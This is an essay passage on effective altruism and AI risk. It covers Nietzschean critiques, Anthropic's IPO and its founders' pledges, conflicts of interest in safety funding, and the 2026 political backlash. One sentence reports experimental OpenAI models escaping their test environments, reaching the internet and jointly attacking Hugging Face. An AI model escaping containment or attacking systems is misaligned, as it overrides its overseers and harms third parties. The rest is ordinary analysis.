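Chappell built that case on Huddleston's reading of Nietzsche. If people earn their worth by serving a great culture, altruists who make them comfortable give them something of little value. Chappell also saw a likeness between this view and effective altruism. A donor who pays for someone else to save lives counts as doing good, much as the person who sweeps Beethoven's floor does for Huddleston's Nietzsche.

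Chappell imagines people who promote excellence as methodically as effective altruists promote wellbeing, and asks where their choices would differ.

| | Effective altruists | Perfectionists |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Save lives and relieve illness | See less point in this unless someone also finds and trains the missing Beethovens and Einsteins |
| Animals | Often give their suffering a high priority | See it as a distraction |
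| Museums and opera houses | Tend to dismiss them as a use of charity | Keep the most valuable ones going, then invest in humanity's future capacities |
| The far future | Want it to go well for whoever is alive | Want people to go on achieving things, and fear a future that is merely pleasant |

They would agree about extinction, since no one can write a symphony or enjoy one if humanity has died out. They would also agree that it is better for fewer children to die in infancy or grow up too poor to develop their abilities.

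But their reasons for preventing extinction could differ in a way that helps the case for AI safety. Longtermists often multiply a tiny reduction in risk by an enormous number of future people, and many readers distrust the result. A perfectionist doesn't have to add up lives. Chappell points out that many of us would rather die in good condition at 75 than live on through a long decline, even if every extra year were mildly pleasant, because we care about the shape of a life as a whole. Someone who thought about civilisation this way could regard extinction as a terrible ending, however many people might have come later.

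Such a person could also resist what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Chappell thinks perfectionism makes it easier to say that the extra lives would add nothing, or would even make the whole worse, although he isn't confident that this is correct.

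Chappell rejects Nietzschean perfectionism because he finds its dismissal of suffering incredible and its indifference to animals appalling. When a reader suggested that ending extreme suffering would be a great cultural achievement, like the eradication of smallpox, Chappell called it an excellent point. By that standard, a perfectionist should also see learning to control a machine more intelligent than its makers as a great achievement.

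He does find one part of the challenge compelling, the attack on mere pleasure. He thinks effective altruists should rule out "wireheading", in which technology stimulates people's brains to keep them content, and aim for futures in which people are both happy and excellent.

### Whose flourishing?

Alexander argues that altruists and vitalists can mostly work on the same things. In his account, altruists try to increase happiness and reduce suffering across a society, while vitalists try to increase its strength, meaning its ability to achieve its goals. Curing diseases, creating wealth and inventing things serve both aims. He even defends malaria nets on vitalist grounds, reasoning that if it costs $4,000 to save a Kenyan who then works for thirty years at $2,000 a year, the world economy gains a net $56,000.

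Alexander thinks altruism and vitalism diverge only in extreme cases, where both become absurd. An altruist who maximised pleasure without limit might put everyone on a heroin drip. A vitalist who maximised struggle without limit might have robots whip people for twenty hours a day until they lifted a weight 0.01 kilograms heavier than their previous best. He attributes the absurdity to taking either goal to infinity, and says people shouldn't hold altruists to the extreme version of their view while letting vitalists keep theirs vague.

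Some vitalists reply that greatness needs war and suffering, which would put them at odds with altruists in ordinary life as well. Alexander doubts it. The United States has had no major war at home since 1945 and has produced the internet and the moon landing, while Iraq has been through about eight major wars and produced much less. That comparison leaves out a great deal, including how rich each country was to begin with, but it is no worse than the usual one between violent Renaissance Italy and peaceful Switzerland, which is credited only with the cuckoo clock.

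Arjun Panickssery, in *Altruism and Nietzscheanism Aren't Fellow Travelers*, replies that Alexander has misdefined vitalism. A Nietzschean wants to help the highest type of person, or at least keep out of that person's way, rather than make a whole population stronger. Altruists and Nietzscheans therefore disagree even in cases much less extreme than heroin drips. A Nietzschean might spend far more on educating geniuses, cut their taxes, and give the sick, poor and elderly lower priority. Panickssery can see the two views being reconciled only if a few people did all the work of advancing humanity and everybody else could only obstruct them, since altruists would then also have reason to favour the few. A reader objected that economic development produces more high achievers, because it gives talented children the chance to use their talent.

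Panickssery has the better reading of Nietzsche, and it is close to Leiter's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Alexander is right about extinction from AI. A catastrophe would kill the next Goethe along with everyone else, so it hardly matters whose benefit the rules are meant to serve. Panickssery's point matters more for regulation. A Nietzschean could object to a law that made the company with the most powerful model wait six months for outside tests, because it would hold back a few exceptional people for the sake of everybody else. The objection could stand even if the country as a whole came out stronger. But it assumes that the people who run AI companies are the highest type. If their model might kill poets and physicists who had no say, a Nietzschean has to decide which geniuses to protect, and the people Nietzsche most admired included more artists than businessmen.

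Alexander's reassurance also fails for the period when AI matters most. He suggests that altruists and vitalists can leave their deepest differences until after the Singularity, when AI begins to transform the world faster than people can follow. But people who work on advanced AI are already making choices about that world. Alexander admits that we would want a moral philosophy fit for a time when robots do everything and there is nothing left to invent, and he thinks no existing one is adequate.

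### Supermen and last men

Andreessen names Nietzsche's last man as his enemy and urges his readers to become "technological supermen". In *Superhuman Fantasies*, a May 2026 essay in The Point, Nicholas Low argues that these supermen would be last men themselves.

Low starts from nihilism, the loss of faith in the value of life. Nietzsche eventually traced this loss to suffering that seems to have no meaning. Religion promised to redeem that suffering, and modern people now hope science will do it. Nietzsche's superman, or *Übermensch*, wouldn't need any such promise. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, a shepherd is choking on a black snake that has crawled into his throat. He bites off its head and leaps up laughing, no longer quite human. Low reads the snake as nihilism and the laughter as a sign that meaningless suffering no longer counts against life.

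Andreessen, by contrast, claims that technology can solve every material problem, and he praises markets for diverting people who might have raised armies into "peacefully productive pursuits". Low argues that someone who hopes to escape hardship this way shares the last man's values, however fast he wants to move. City Journal's reviewer similarly thinks Nietzsche would have seen techno-optimism as another secular form of Christianity, with engineers building the Kingdom of Heaven on earth, and points out that technological abundance produces last men. The reviewer adds that Andreessen reverses Land's view, since Andreessen says the machinery of technology and markets works for us, whereas Land thinks we work for it.

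Andreessen has also called Elon Musk the closest thing to an *Übermensch* alive today, and compared Musk's dictatorial way of running companies to master morality. But Nietzsche didn't want to bring master morality back, as a Nietzsche scholar explains in *Highlights From The Comments On Nietzsche*, a collection of replies to Alexander. Nietzsche thought the ancient nobles were crude, and he called the guilty conscience that replaced their outlook an illness in the way pregnancy is one, because something new could come of it.

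Low's dismissal is too quick only where he says that working for a technology company is for the last man. Building a new kind of AI is hard, and many people fail at it. If Reginster is right that Nietzsche valued overcoming resistance, then Nietzsche would have good reason to respect an engineer who spends ten years on a problem she may fail to solve, whether she is trying to make AI more powerful or to make it safe. Accelerationists can find some support in Nietzsche for the way they work, but much less for the painless world they say they are working towards.

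### What would people do all day?

If AI does what its builders hope, it will supply medicine, goods and entertainment with very little human effort. An altruist may welcome this, and it isn't obvious that ease alone turns people into last men. Alexander mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation that prevents her from feeling pain or anxiety. She has been a successful teacher, wife and mother. But her pupils needed a teacher, and if machines do every job better, people might lose that kind of purpose as well as the pain.

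How bad this would be depends on which reading of Nietzsche is right. People have kept playing chess for decades although computers can beat the best players, so they can evidently find resistance to overcome even when nothing depends on it. On Reginster's reading, that might be fairly satisfactory. On Leiter's, the question is whether a young Beethoven would still bother to learn composition if a machine could produce a better quartet in a minute. Huddleston's reading gives the most cause for concern, because machines would sweep the floors as well as write the music.

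This criticism applies mainly to the companies trying to build such a world, and much less to anyone who wants to slow them down. But it also applies in part to safety researchers, because AI can't provide a life of dependable ease unless people can control it. Many of these researchers want AI to do what people ask. Zarathustra's crowd asked to become last men, and an obedient AI would have granted the request. An AI that refused because it had its own view of what makes a life worth living would make the same mistake as the wealthy friend who reopens a failed business without asking whether its owner ever liked the work.

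## Do effective altruists profit from the AI work they call altruistic?

Some critics complain that effective altruists make money from the AI work they call altruistic. This complaint is more common than that of Nietzsche's modern admirers, who say effective altruists hold exceptional people back. Much of the criticism about profit concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has close personal ties to effective altruism, and is now one of the most valuable companies in the world.

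### What Anthropic is worth, and who has promised to give it away

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic also sold shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies, and the two sales together raised about $119.5 billion. The share price fell to about $82 in late November, then passed $110 on 1 December.

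Anthropic has seven founders, and each owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price, but at $83 a share the pledge is worth $112 billion. A founder who kept it in full would still have shares worth about $4 billion.

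Anthropic described these pledges in its S-1, the document that a company files with the US regulator before it lists, as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled when they will give, how much, or to whom. Their pledge is the largest of several promises connected with the company:

| Who has promised | Worth at $83 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
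| The seven founders | $112 billion | They can change their minds, and most of their shares may be locked up for a year |
| Anthropic's employees | About $20 billion | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic, matching its employees' gifts | About $46 billion | Depends on what the employees give |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | The company has announced no timetable for paying it out |

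The two figures for employees' gifts come from a TechCrunch estimate, which Canelakes cites at $95 a share and the table converts to $83. About half the staff take part. The company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each share a newer employee gives. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Those taking part have therefore pledged an average of about $7.5 million each, though early employees probably account for most of that. Some use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. Donors can't take the money back, but no rule sets a minimum that the fund must pay out each year.

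Nobody knows how much of this money will reach effective-altruist causes. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects billions of dollars to go to the movement. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, thinks many of Anthropic's newly rich staff are effective altruists, whether or not they admit it.

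In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that two Anthropic founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had signed the Giving What We Can pledge. A third founder, Ben Mann, once wrote a post explaining why he identified as an effective altruist. But some of the first gifts look quite ordinary. Anthropic has promised $50 million to charities around San Francisco, starting with a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy collection. The US Treasury Secretary says that at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children.

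Longterm Wiki estimated that $25 billion to $70 billion was likely to reach the movement's causes when Anthropic was worth $350 billion, and counted only two of the seven founders as having strong documented ties to the movement. Scaling that range to today's valuation gives roughly $107 billion to $300 billion, but the top of the range can't be right because all the promises in the table add up to about $248 billion. A cruder guess is $32 billion at the listing price, assuming the two founders with strong ties keep their pledges and give all the money to effective-altruist causes, while the other five give nothing to them. That is about four times what Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, has directed to all its causes since 2014.

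The charge that donors profit from their giving is more serious if the money goes to people like themselves than if it goes to malaria nets, where it's hard to see how they would profit.

### Does the movement fund itself?

Writing in Jacobin, Jacob Davis accuses the movement of having become a "playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group around the technology industry. He finds the case for effective giving fairly appealing, and thinks critics who attack it have missed this problem. His evidence is Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025. Of roughly $840 million in grants, nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, while about $150 million (18 per cent) went to global health and development. In 2017 the same funder, under its old name, gave global health nearly three times as much as AI.

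Davis argues that AI safety fails effective altruists' own tests for choosing a cause. He says extra work on it can't make much progress, because nobody has a robust technical plan for making advanced AI safe, and that a field whose leading company is worth $1.5 trillion can't be called neglected. He says AI safety does offer a way to spread money around a community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. He also points out that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently gave an administrative job to Caroline Ellison, who was convicted for her part in Bankman-Fried's fraud.

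The argument about neglect is flawed because a company's valuation is not funding for safety work. Investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they expect it to sell a great deal of AI, and a researcher at a small non-profit can't spend any of that on safety tests. If anything, a richer industry needs more inspection. His point about tractability is better, but a problem can be worth working on before anyone has a plan for solving all of it, as cancer was for most of the last century.

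Davis makes a more damaging claim, that much safety research also makes AI more capable. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. He says this has made models perform much better without making them reliably safe. If he is right, a charitable grant for such research can raise a company's revenue, and some of the company's shareholders may belong to the same movement as the donor.

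But Davis's figures show only which causes Coefficient Giving favours, not who receives the money. An AI safety grant does mostly pay the salaries of educated people in rich countries, while a grant for malaria nets buys something for a family in Malawi or Nigeria. But cancer research grants also mostly pay such salaries, and nobody concludes from this that oncologists are self-dealing. To prove self-dealing in AI safety, Davis would need to show that the research is useless or that grantmakers favour their friends over better applicants. The Ellison case is a single example, and he reports that it caused "considerable uproar", so many people in the movement presumably thought it was wrong.

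Pollard lists the effective altruism community among the causes that Coefficient Giving supports. These grants fit the description of a movement funding itself, even if they eventually bring in more money for other people.

### Is more money going to AI or to global health?

Davis's figures seem to contradict Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had told the news agency AFP two weeks earlier, in the story eNCA carried, that global health had been ahead of AI "for many years".

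Davis and Robinson could both be right, because Davis counts one funder's grants in one year, while Robinson is talking about the whole movement over many years. GiveWell also directs gifts from many donors other than Coefficient Giving to its recommended global health charities, and Olvera credits GiveWell with saving about 340,000 lives.

Robinson gave AFP no figures. In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent about $340 million more on long-term risks than on global health, so for his claim to hold that year, other donors in the movement would have had to favour global health over AI by more than that. They may well have done, but that depends on whom one counts as a donor in the movement. Someone who finds GiveWell through a newspaper article and pays for malaria nets may never have heard of effective altruism. If such gifts count, Robinson's claim is much easier to defend.

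A total for all those years also wouldn't address Davis's claim that the movement's priorities have changed. Coefficient Giving has since moved somewhat the other way. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more money to become available for this kind of work, according to Pollard. Neither man counts people's working time. A researcher who takes a safety job at an AI company contributes her career, but lists of grants don't include that contribution.

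### Can the movement restrain companies its members partly own?

Connor Williams, in the online magazine AI Frontiers, objects more to the source of the money than to its use. He argues that effective altruism is too closely tied to AI companies to stop them, and that "humanists" should take over that work.

Effective altruism has visible ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and the funder that became Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

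People also move from the funder to the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his nearly seven years at the movement's main funder, where he led a team that studied how much was at stake in AI, and his move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he says he speaks only for himself.

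These ties matter most when somebody has to check Anthropic's work. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. The new version recommends that major AI companies get independent bodies to review their safety claims, and it bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, warned that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from people who own them.

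Other members have given similar warnings. One commenter on the movement's forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and warned that the groups they funded could look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Coefficient Giving has admitted that much of the charitable money for AI safety comes from it, and has asked other funders to correct for its blind spots.

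Safety groups differ widely on whether to take money from AI companies and their staff, according to Transformer. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from the large laboratories. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published no policy on gifts from AI companies' staff. Transformer itself has a conflict of interest, which it discloses, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

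Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says that Coefficient Giving won't fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. That might be true, but a funder could also turn the group down because it doubts that a campaign to pause AI would work, and we can't tell from one refusal which reason applies.

Williams's charge seems strongest when applied to work on stopping AI companies rather than inspecting them. Transformer expects money from Anthropic's staff to favour groups that test models, do technical safety research or write practical rules, and doubts that much will go to PauseAI or MIRI. Those donors may sincerely want Anthropic to find its models' faults, but they have much less reason to fund a campaign that would make their shares worthless. A movement that relied on them could become quite good at telling companies how to build AI carefully but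 seldom ask whether they should build it.

### How money can bias an honest person

A conflict of interest exists when someone who ought to judge a question fairly stands to gain from one of the answers. The usual problem is that the person misjudges the question without realizing it, though people often hear the phrase as an accusation of lying.

Suppose the leukaemia doctor who joined an AI laboratory's safety team is now paid partly in shares. She checks a dangerous model with a test that detects the danger 80 per cent of the time. If she accepted the first result, she would wrongly clear the model 20 per cent of the time. But a failed test would delay the launch, so when the model fails, she runs the test again in case the result was a mistake, and goes by the second result. When the model passes, she sees no reason to repeat the test. She will now clear it 36 per cent of the time, because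 it passes at once 20 per cent of the time and fails and then passes another 16 per cent of the time.

The doctor's mistake was to double-check only the bad news. She hasn't lied or hidden a result, and double-checking an alarm is good practice. She could make this mistake without ever thinking about her shares, and could then truthfully say that money had never crossed her mind.

Some people think the danger of AI protects against this sort of bias. In the LessWrong discussion of *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, one reader pointed out that being rich is no use if the world ends first. Another replied that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival is at stake in a particular case, or that a given action would help, and that "even honorable humans" tend to rationalise when things are so unclear.

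The second reader is right, even about someone who sees the risk clearly. Suppose an engineer believes that keeping quiet about a flaw adds one in a million to the chance that AI kills everyone, and that speaking up would cost him $5 million in shares. If he thinks only of himself, he will keep quiet, because people accept a one-in-a-million risk of death whenever they drive a couple of hundred miles. But his silence causes eight thousand deaths in expectation across the world's eight billion people, so he should speak up if he counts them all. The risk to his own life therefore protects others very little, and a great deal depends on whether his altruism is real.

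Bias can also enter a movement without changing anybody's mind. Suppose some researchers sincerely disagree about whether AI companies can build AI safely. The optimists can take jobs at those companies that come with shares, while the pessimists turn the jobs down on principle. If the companies do well, the optimists will have money to give to research they think sensible. Ten years later they will employ more people, fund more fellowships and probably have more influence on students, even though nobody has slanted an argument for money.

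Some people guard against this in themselves. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a discussion of Anthropic's early backers, one commenter explains why they kept out of the company. They mainly didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in work they thought dangerous, but they also feared becoming biased in its favour, in what they thought and said.

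### Does giving the money away solve the problem?

The most natural defence of Anthropic's founders is that people who give away four-fifths of a fortune can't have been motivated by money. That's a fair point if they do give it away. The pledges aren't binding, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard quotes, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and scathing critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he mostly trusts Anthropic's staff to keep their promises. David Callahan, who edits a publication about philanthropy, agreed, and asked what else they would do with all the money.

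The conflict of interest remains even if everyone keeps their pledge. Each extra dollar on the share price adds about $1.3 billion to what the founders have promised to give. At $3,500 to prevent a death from malaria, that would save about 380,000 lives, more than GiveWell has saved so far. The real number would be much lower, because nobody could spend that much on malaria nets and keep preventing deaths at that price. But a founder who reasoned like this would have a far better excuse for protecting the share price than a founder who was just greedy. Many people would be ashamed to play down a safety problem to stay rich, but they might feel less ashamed, or not notice they were doing it, if the money was meant for dying children. Giving away the fortune removes most of the selfish interest but may make the remaining bias harder to see. This is separate from any risk that generous people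 excuse themselves too easily.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, have gone further than a pledge. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the couple moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. That is good evidence against the claim that they fund AI safety to get richer. It's weaker evidence of independence, because the spokesperson didn't name the non-profit. If it still holds the shares and supports causes they care about, those causes will benefit when Anthropic does well. Selling the shares would have ended that link, but charity would have missed out on a great deal of money if the price later rose.

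Defenders also say that many safety workers earn less than they could. This is very likely true of researchers at universities and small non-profits who could get a job at an AI company, and Davis's talk of a playground is unfair to them. The defence is less convincing for people inside the companies. An engineer who took a pay cut to join Anthropic in 2021 may now own shares worth millions. Her pay cut is evidence of why she joined, but not of how she will judge a safety problem now that she has so much to lose.

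Jacob Coxon's resignation is better evidence, because he reportedly left Anthropic two months before his shares would have become his to keep. Coxon, a researcher, quit in September 2026 and warned publicly about AI. In a critical account, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the industry and chose his timing with help from a network of effective altruists who know how to attract publicity. But even Goertzel calls the fear "heartfelt", and good timing for publicity would not have given Coxon his shares. He seems to have put his beliefs ahead of a lot of money. It is unknown how many of his former colleagues would do the same, since people who stay don't usually have to choose so publicly.

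The last defence is that a company that only wanted money would be unlikely to tell customers that its product might kill them. Some critics suspect that the warnings serve a commercial purpose, such as winning rules that shut out competitors, but Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives good reasons to think the fear is sincere. Many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and experts with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

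This is good evidence against the claim that money created the fear. But besides thinking that AI is dangerous, people at Anthropic believe that careful people should be building it and that they themselves are careful enough. Alexander's academics weren't asked whether they agreed with that, and the founders' early warnings don't support it. It may still be true, but it is the belief they profit from as shareholders, so people who own no shares and don't rely on donations from shareholders need to check it.

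## Is concern about AI risk a bid for power?

Some critics think effective altruists want the power to decide what everyone else may build, and that money matters to them mainly as a way to get it. A person could still want that power after giving away every share they own. Critics on the right accuse the movement of frightening the public in order to control AI, while critics on the left say it gives some very rich people a flattering reason to run the future.

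### The attacks of autumn 2026

The charge entered American politics in September 2026, after weeks of alarming news. OpenAI reported that experimental models had escaped their secure test environments, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed.

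Donald Trump answered on the 14th with six social media posts. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy". He accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Other officials attacked effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo that circulated in the White House the following week. In it, an outside political adviser to Trump accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families"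 and named Amodei as one of its builders.

Nolan and Forlini suggest that the administration and other opponents of regulation attacked the movement to discredit a much broader worry about AI before it could lead to new laws. Singer replied by pointing to the lives that effective altruists' donations are expected to save. He also suggested a motive for the administration's attack, saying he was not surprised that an administration that had made devastating cuts to foreign aid would target this movement in particular.

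### The tyrant as philanthropist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes the most elaborate version of the charge. He expects a global tyranny, which he calls the Antichrist, to arrive promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He thinks the Antichrist would present itself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, perhaps even an effective altruist.

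Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, summarises an essay on this theme that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe. Their Antichrist is a kindly administrator who harmonises the world's regulations and uses the fear of AI, climate change or nuclear war to justify sweeping authority. They base him partly on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which people come to love the Antichrist before they obey him.

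Thiel treats people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's unwitting foot soldiers. He doesn't accuse AI safety researchers of lying, but he thinks that by campaigning for treaties and moratoriums, such people are building institutions that a tyrant could later take over.

This worry doesn't depend on the theology. Governments have often exaggerated a threat to gain emergency powers, and an institution can outlive the good intentions of its founders. But a would-be tyrant and an honest official would both warn people about a real danger, so we have to find out whether the danger is real. Thiel takes the fears about AI seriously, but he has guessed that AI will matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s. He also thinks that a society without growth will turn vicious, and that little besides AI is producing growth. On those assumptions,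 slowing AI down would be a mistake. Someone who thinks AI has a real chance of killing everyone could share all of Thiel's fear of world government and still conclude that AI should be slowed down.

His use of St Paul is also strained. In the usual reading of the verse, people say "peace and safety" because they believe all is well, and disaster then takes them by surprise. That seems to fit a president who calls the danger a hoax better than it fits Yudkowsky, who warns of disaster.

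Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, makes a secular version of the argument. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for The Free Press, Sankar (2026) compares effective altruists to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into humanity's future and a right to make others comply. He says the movement's overlapping institutions agree on only one thing about the future, "that you should not be in control of it". Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, reports that Sankar also cites Bankman-Fried's promise to spend his fortune protecting humanity as a warning that such talk can hide self-interest.

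The comparison has some basis. Effective altruists think they saw a danger before most people did, and many want to restrict what others may build. But Lenin's party took power by force and banned its rivals, whereas AI safety campaigners mostly sign letters and ask legislatures for laws, which a later legislature can repeal. Ordinary Americans don't control AI now either, since a handful of companies decide what to train and when to release it. A vanguard is also supposed to know something that the masses don't, but Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

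### Eugenics and utopia

Critics on the left complain more that effective altruists serve the technology industry than that they want to stop it. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they already wanted to build. Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thinks Trump criticised the movement for the wrong thing, because its other excesses are far worse than its pessimism about AI.

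The scholarly version comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym "TESCREAL" in 2023 for seven overlapping movements. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critique of the label, explains what each letter stands for:

| Movement | What its members want or expect |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology that enhances people, for example with indefinitely long lives or new senses |
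| Extropianism | To settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman machine intelligence in the fairly near future |
| Cosmism | Much the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | Better decisions and truer beliefs, in a community that Yudkowsky founded |
| Effective altruism | To do the most good, using evidence and reason |
| Longtermism | To improve the far future |

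In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost anything a person can. They trace the movements' ideals to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They think the race harms people who are already badly off and concentrates power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They recommend building systems for defined tasks instead, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

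Some evidence supports this ancestry. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom listed less intelligent people having more children as a possible threat to humanity, though he expected genetic engineering to overtake the problem.

Using this history as an argument against AI safety work, though, risks the genetic fallacy that Nietzsche warned historians about. A person could find posthumans repulsive and still fear that a machine will escape its makers' control. Many people who fear this presumably have no interest in living for ever. The history is more useful as a reason to check what particular people want. If a researcher says that AI must go well "for humanity", it's fair to ask whether this includes people who don't want enhancement, and whether anyone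 has asked them what they want.

The label also groups people who are now fighting each other. Gebru and Torres apply it both to those who want to build AGI quickly and to those who fear it, because both expect a superhuman machine to bring either utopia or ruin. This similarity is real and explains why the left can dislike Thiel and Yudkowsky equally. But a law that delayed a dangerous model would please Yudkowsky and infuriate Thiel, so a theory about their shared intellectual origins doesn't help a legislator decide whether to vote for it.

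The word has spread from academic papers to the student press. In *P(doom)*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Mathur (2026) uses it to explain how a government account came to announce that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) makes a similar complaint without relying on the acronym. She points out that SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, sold its shares partly by claiming that the industry is close to superintelligence, and asks why anyone would bet democracy on beliefs she considers cult-like.

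### Are the warnings sincere?

These critics make three different claims, often in the same paragraph:

1. The people who warn about AI don't believe what they say.
2. The warnings increase the power of the people who give them.
3. A small group shouldn't decide the future of AI for everyone.

Thiel rejects the first claim, at least for the researchers he writes about, but others accept it. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* claims that because a researcher who resigned from Anthropic had joined so recently, he had "clearly arrived" meaning to quit. But he could also have left quickly because he disliked what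 he found there.

Concern about AI risk is older than the AI companies, so they can't have invented it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Much of the modern worry developed in the rationalist community, which Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, traces to a blog that began around 2006. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

People have also acted on the fear against their own interests or their employers'. Coxon gave up his shares. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his resignation note, in which he wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Duncan, a software engineer, is very critical of the community behind these warnings, so he had no reason to flatter Coxon. Kanchwala reports that two Google DeepMind safety researchers,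 Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also left and spoke publicly about the danger. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement that Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) summarises as a plea to the White House to slow their own companies down. Pirate Wires is hostile to the movement but accepts that the signatories "are scared of what they've built".

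A few of these people may enjoy the attention, but it is much harder to believe that all of them are pretending, especially when their warnings could lower the value of their colleagues' shares. The first claim looks false for most of the people accused.

This doesn't settle the second claim, because someone who sincerely believes that humanity may die out has a stronger reason to seek power than almost anyone else. Good evidence of sincerity could therefore increase a critic's worry.

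### Who gains from the rules?

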